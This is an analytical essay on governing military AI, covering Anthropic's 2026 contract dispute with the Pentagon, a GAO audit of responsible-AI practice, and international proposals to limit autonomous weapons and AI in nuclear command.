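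In 2026 a supplier tried to set its own limits. The Pentagon demanded use of Anthropic's language model Claude, which ran on its classified networks, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. According to ABC News, that designation is meant to protect national security systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued.

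Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said it excluded autonomous weapons because the technology was not yet reliable enough for them and because people should make the final decision to use force. The first reason could weaken if tests improved, but the second might not. Neither reason depends on whether a particular use is legal.

The reliability argument is strong for a weapon that must recognise unfamiliar targets over a wide area, because testers cannot sample everything it may meet. It is weaker for narrow uses, such as a model that only chooses which of two verified interceptors to fire at a drone over an empty firing range. The exclusion might still cover that model, although it would pose a much smaller risk. Because the exclusion concerns the final decision to use force, it also leaves out much of the danger. Software that helps prepare targets can contribute to a wrongful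 strike even when a person approves it, and Bloomberg reports that the military used Anthropic's tools in operations against Iran.

The Pentagon's position is mainly about who should have authority over how a system is used. Officials answer to elected leaders and courts, whereas a company answers to its owners. A commander also cannot plan an operation around a tool that its supplier might withdraw halfway through. These are serious reasons not to give a company control over a system in use, but they do not show that every lawful use is safe. An attack can be lawful even when it relies on an unreliable identification of the target. And because "all lawful purposes" does not specify the conditions a system would operate in, nobody could design a test that covers it.

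The Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If so, Anthropic's exclusion of such uses might have made little practical difference at first. The dispute was over who could decide to allow them later.

Memorandum 11 settles part of this dispute in the government's favour. It requires contracts to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system, and it directs agencies to end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy. Small Wars Journal reports that waivers can last at most a year. In June 2026 Nguyen still considered it unresolved whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide which uses are permissible, and he argued for Congress. A court ruling on whether the government treated Anthropic lawfully would not establish whether a language model is reliable enough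 to control a weapon.

A contract could require the supplier to state the tasks and conditions for which it has test results, but give it no means of switching the system off. The Pentagon could use the system outside those limits only after testing the new use itself, with a named official responsible for the decision. The supplier would lose its veto over military operations, but the people using the system would still learn what the supplier knows about the model's weaknesses.

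### What the October 2026 audit found

On 14 October 2026 GAO published an audit of how the Pentagon applies its own guidance on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* describes the findings. The auditors surveyed 10 officials from 10 of the department's more than 300 projects. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

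Most had taken at least initial steps to follow six principles that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo, and some were still at an early stage. The other answers were less reassuring:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

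The first answer is the hardest to interpret. A team that has identified risks may have a dangerous system, or may have looked more carefully than the teams on the remaining four projects. The answer about monitoring is more worrying, because without monitoring nobody may notice when conditions no longer match the tests. How serious this is depends on the project. The 2021 memo only encourages monitoring, but Directive 3000.09 requires it for weapons, so an official in charge of a weapon ought to know who will do it.

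The audit also found a staff shortage. The division that helps projects apply the principles had permission in 2023 to hire 10 people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. There are more than 300 projects, or over 100 for each person. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the shortage and clarify the responsibilities and meeting schedule of the office that oversees the work. The Pentagon agreed, but had not made the changes by 22 October.

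Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. If GAO had drawn them at random, 3 out of 10 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent, or roughly 20 to 195 of 300 projects. If the auditors chose them for variety, that interval would not apply. The auditors would need a random sample of about 64 projects to estimate a share of around 30 per cent to within 10 percentage points.

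A small sample can also miss rare but serious problems. Suppose that 15 of the 300 projects had no plan for switching off a faulty system. A random sample of 10 would miss all of them about 59 per cent of the time. The audit is therefore good evidence that some projects depart from the guidance, but poor evidence of how many do or whether the sample included the worst ones.

It also relies on what officials reported about their own projects, and it measures whether projects followed guidance rather than how often their systems fail. A project could follow all six principles and still misidentify vehicles. A more useful audit would group projects by task, because missing monitoring matters more in a tool that identifies targets than in one that sorts spare parts. It would then take a random sample from each group and compare each project's declared operating envelope with its test results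 and actual use.

Hegseth has argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That may be true of a particular system, such as a drone alarm for a base under attack. To show that it is true of more than 300 projects, the Pentagon would have to know how often each one fails and how much harm each delay does, but three of the ten officials could not say whether anyone would be monitoring.

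## International proposals to exclude or limit some uses

International proposals are meant to limit both sides of a war, whereas national rules such as the American directive bind only the forces of the country that writes them. Most of these proposals concern autonomous weapons, and many rely on some form of the criteria of predictability and reversibility.

### The Red Cross position

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and assists victims of war, proposed that states adopt new rules banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* also recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that apply force directly to people, and limits on all others. The limits would cover the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, the presence of civilians, and human supervision.

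ICRC (2026), the newest edition of its position, extends the first ban to weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Suppose 3,000 independent trials in one stretch of sea show that a weapon mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian ships for warships, but engineers cannot explain its individual classifications. One government could call the weapon sufficiently predictable while another bans it because nobody can explain those classifications. An observer quoted by Defense One (2021) expected this argument over what counts as unpredictable.

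In a joint appeal carried in Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the heads of the UN and the ICRC described machine learning as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This description is too broad, because a classifier frozen after training does not change in use, and testers can measure its error rate under stated conditions. It is much more accurate for software that keeps learning in the field, since earlier tests covered a different version of the program.

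The ban on targeting people is proposed for other reasons. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands becomes protected from attack within seconds, and a wounded soldier may be protected without making any gesture. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also warns that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire such weapons.

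Armed forces already observe many of the proposed limits. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present. An operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception to these practices. The proposed limits would therefore have little effect on existing ship and base defences, and would mainly restrict newer weapons that search for targets over land.

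### How each limit narrows the operating envelope

Suppose a drone searches 400 square kilometres for four hours and attacks military lorries. There are 2,000 civilian lorries in the area at the start, and 500 more arrive every hour. The drone mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian lorries for a target, so the expected number of mistakes is

(lorries at the start + arrivals per hour × hours) × error rate = (2,000 + 500 × 4) ÷ 1,000 = 4

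Each row of the table adds one limit to those in the rows above. The figures are based on the simplifying assumption that a tenth of the area contains a tenth of the lorries and receives a tenth of the arrivals.

| Limit | New condition | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 square kilometres, four hours, any military lorry | 4 |
| Area | 40 square kilometres | 0.4 |
| Duration | One hour | 0.25 |
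| Type of target | Tracked missile launchers only, which cuts the error rate to 1 in 10,000 | 0.025 |
| Scale | One attack per flight | About 0.025, and never more than one mistaken attack |

The time limit cuts the expected mistakes by less than half, even though the drone searches for only a quarter as long, because 200 civilian lorries are already in the smaller area when it arrives. A shorter flight also leaves less time for the commander's knowledge of the area to become outdated. For example, a column of refugees might enter a valley three hours after the last reconnaissance flight. Restricting the drone to places without civilians would prevent more mistakes than any limit in the table, if somebody can establish that a place has none.

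The ICRC wants to limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. In its example, a civilian bus carries troops and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes, a change of status that a tank does not undergo. The rule restricts what people may send the weapon to attack, but the software can still mistake a bus for a tank. An enemy who hides launchers among buses could also raise the error rate for the whole area, so the limits reduce the amount of testing required but do not replace it.

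### The text negotiated in Geneva

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on a two-tier draft that would prohibit some of these systems and regulate the rest.

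The first tier of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) forbids the use of lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law of armed conflict requires. It also bans inherently indiscriminate weapons. Under the second tier, states should limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also test the system, including in realistic simulations, and ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.

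Under the draft, states should also make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", that it can destroy or disable itself, or both. A munition that destroys itself after two hours could therefore qualify even if nobody can stop it before then. Its self-destruction would protect people who find it the next day, but not people it attacks in the first hour. The clause could prevent a mistaken strike only if "timely" meant within the correction window.

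Successive texts in these talks differed on whether to mention predictability. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings, reported that some participants in January 2026 regretted the loss of earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. According to the ICRC, the July draft report restored predictability, requiring the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. References to design and development were also removed.

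Some of the substance remained. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, summarised the result for a preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said the measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. A tester could use that requirement, but without the word "reliability", a government can more easily argue that it need not measure how often the weapon fails.

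The group also settled part of the definition. In a United Nations transcript of the session on 4 September, In den Bosch explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a Patriot battery would seem to count even while its crew approves each shot, because it also has an automatic mode. The definition can exclude a weapon sent against a particular formation that its users have identified, but not one that picks its own targets from a class. Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction.

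### The November 2026 Review Conference

The group's text went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026. At the March session that year, the number of states in favour of negotiations had risen from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. By September it was 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

The CCW decides by consensus, so majority support is not enough. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, describes an unsuccessful proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating rules. The conference instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments,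 and reports that several meetings were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections.

The group may recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the parties have committed for the first time to developing an instrument, but any one of them can still block it in 2028 or insist that it be voluntary.

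Some countries might instead pursue a treaty outside the CCW, In den Bosch warned in March (Al-Monitor, 2026). In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee that, according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. Supporters of a separate treaty could write stricter rules without everyone's consent. But the rules would bind only the states that joined, which would probably not include the countries that develop most of the weapons.

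### China's five features

China took a narrower approach in a working paper it submitted to the expert group in 2022. It divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable ones five basic features:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough force to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
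- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

The paper describes unacceptable weapons as having all five of these features together. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, the ban covers hardly anything. An anti-personnel mine is lethal, works without human control, cannot be called off by its user and does not distinguish a soldier from a child, but the ban would not cover it because it does not learn. Nor would the ban cover a drone that attacks everyone it sees and rewrites its own tactics, as long as its user could stop it. No commander would want a weapon with all five features, since it would also attack the commander's own troops.

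The list would be more useful if it applied only to weapons that are both lethal and autonomous, and banned those that met any one of its other three criteria. Treating all five criteria as separate grounds for a ban would exclude too much, because almost every weapon is lethal. The narrower rule would cover the mine and both kinds of drone. It would still need a time limit for termination, because an interceptor that nobody can recall during an eight-second flight poses a different problem from a munition that circles for hours.

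China describes acceptable weapons as those that humans always control and can suspend at any time. Many weapons fit neither this description nor China's description of unacceptable weapons. For example, humans cannot suspend a radar-hunting munition that has no data link, but the munition does not learn or attack indiscriminately, so its status under China's paper is unclear.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

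The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

States that endorse the declaration agree to give military AI explicit, well-defined uses and to test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should check that its critical safety features have not deteriorated. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and respond to it, for instance by disengaging or deactivating the system. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, so unlike the Geneva text, it applies to a program like Maven.

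These commitments correspond closely to an operating envelope, a test programme and a correction window. None of them is quantified, so a state that fires 30 test shots and one that fires 3,000 could both call their testing rigorous. The declaration also does not require states to publish results, so outsiders cannot tell which states have changed their practice.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have pursued similar aims with a wider group, and their documents are also voluntary. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action that the United States and China supported. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action.

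At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of principles on human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States and China, which have the largest military AI programmes, did not sign. Support fell as the technology spread.

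### Nuclear release

Governments agree most widely on excluding AI from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. No test can show that AI can be trusted with this decision, and keeping a person in charge gives up little military advantage as long as that person can still act in time.

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar joint commitment that year at the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not party to either joint statement.

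The joint commitment of the three Western powers covers actions that inform a decision, so it applies to some warning and advice. The American-Chinese statement covers only the decision itself. A government could comply fully with that statement even if software detected the attack, estimated its size, ranked the possible replies and gave the leader six minutes to choose. The Western commitment requires only that people stay involved in critical actions, and it does not forbid AI in them or specify which actions are critical.

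This gap matters because a false warning can lead to a mistaken launch even under a sound launch rule. Suppose a warning program assesses 100 ambiguous signals a year and wrongly reports an attack for 1 in 1,000 of them. It will raise a false alarm about once in ten years, and if no real attack occurs in that time, every alarm will be false. Human control then depends on whether the leader has independent evidence and time to examine it. Stanislav Petrov had some of both in 1983.

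A stricter rule could require that at least one warning channel work without AI and that officers see its raw readings before any software's assessment. Officers would still benefit from AI's faster detection, and they could check its warnings against those readings. Governments would still have to trust one another to comply, because no government lets a rival inspect its nuclear command software.

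The first version of the Political Declaration contained a commitment to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023 dropped it. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. More than 110 states voted in favour, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against. Their votes show reluctance to let other states set the terms. They do not show that either country wants automated launch, since the United States had already promised to keep people involved.

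### Objections to a treaty

At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that the law of armed conflict fully applies to these weapons and that he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions. He wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, and said the weapons could reduce harm. Türkiye joined the consensus on the group's text only on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations, and it opposes using the text as the basis for a treaty.

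The ICRC accepts that existing law already prohibits some autonomous weapons, but replies that states disagree about which limits follow from that law. One state may read the duty to take precautions as allowing a drone to search for half an hour, while another may allow a day. A treaty could settle such differences only if it set specific limits, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. A clause that only forbids weapons whose effects nobody can limit "as required" by existing law adds much less, so Russia's objection is stronger against the negotiated text than against the ICRC's proposal. Supporting the claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm would require comparing them with human error rates, which hardly any army has measured.

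Another objection is that definitions will fail because technology changes and designers will work around them. The capability test partly answers this, because a manufacturer cannot escape the definition by adding an approval button to a weapon that also works without one. But a weapon that always requires approval falls outside the definition, even if the operator has one second per target and approves nearly everything. The ICRC also excludes decision support systems from its definition, so neither text would have covered the reported use of Lavender. States would need separate rules for that task, probably based on review time and measured error rates.

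Compliance is also hard to verify. A software update could allow a drone that once needed a pilot's approval to attack by itself, with no visible change from outside. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in an attack. Türkiye rejects any reading of the text that would require sharing source code or training data, which would be the most direct evidence.

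Supporters can answer that many rules of war, including the ban on deliberately attacking civilians, have no inspectors either, and that states still find them worth having. The ICRC points to the protocol on blinding lasers, which prohibited a weapon before armies used it widely. The comparison is imperfect because blinding lasers were a specialised weapon that armies could do without, whereas autonomy is a function that many weapons share.

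Limits on where a weapon operates and what it attacks would be a better start for a verifiable treaty than a general duty of human control, because they are easier to check. If a state has declared that a weapon operates only within a marked area, wreckage 30 kilometres outside that area is evidence of a breach or a fault. A pattern of strikes on people would be evidence that a weapon is not limited to attacking vehicles. There is no such physical evidence of whether a person properly considered each target, so investigators would need protected logs to establish it.

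Even a clear treaty rule may not survive if member states think an enemy ignores it. Several European countries have recently left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of threats from Russia, although mines are much easier to define and find than software. A ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would face the same pressure in a long war, especially if jamming were cutting the radio links between one side's pilots and their drones.
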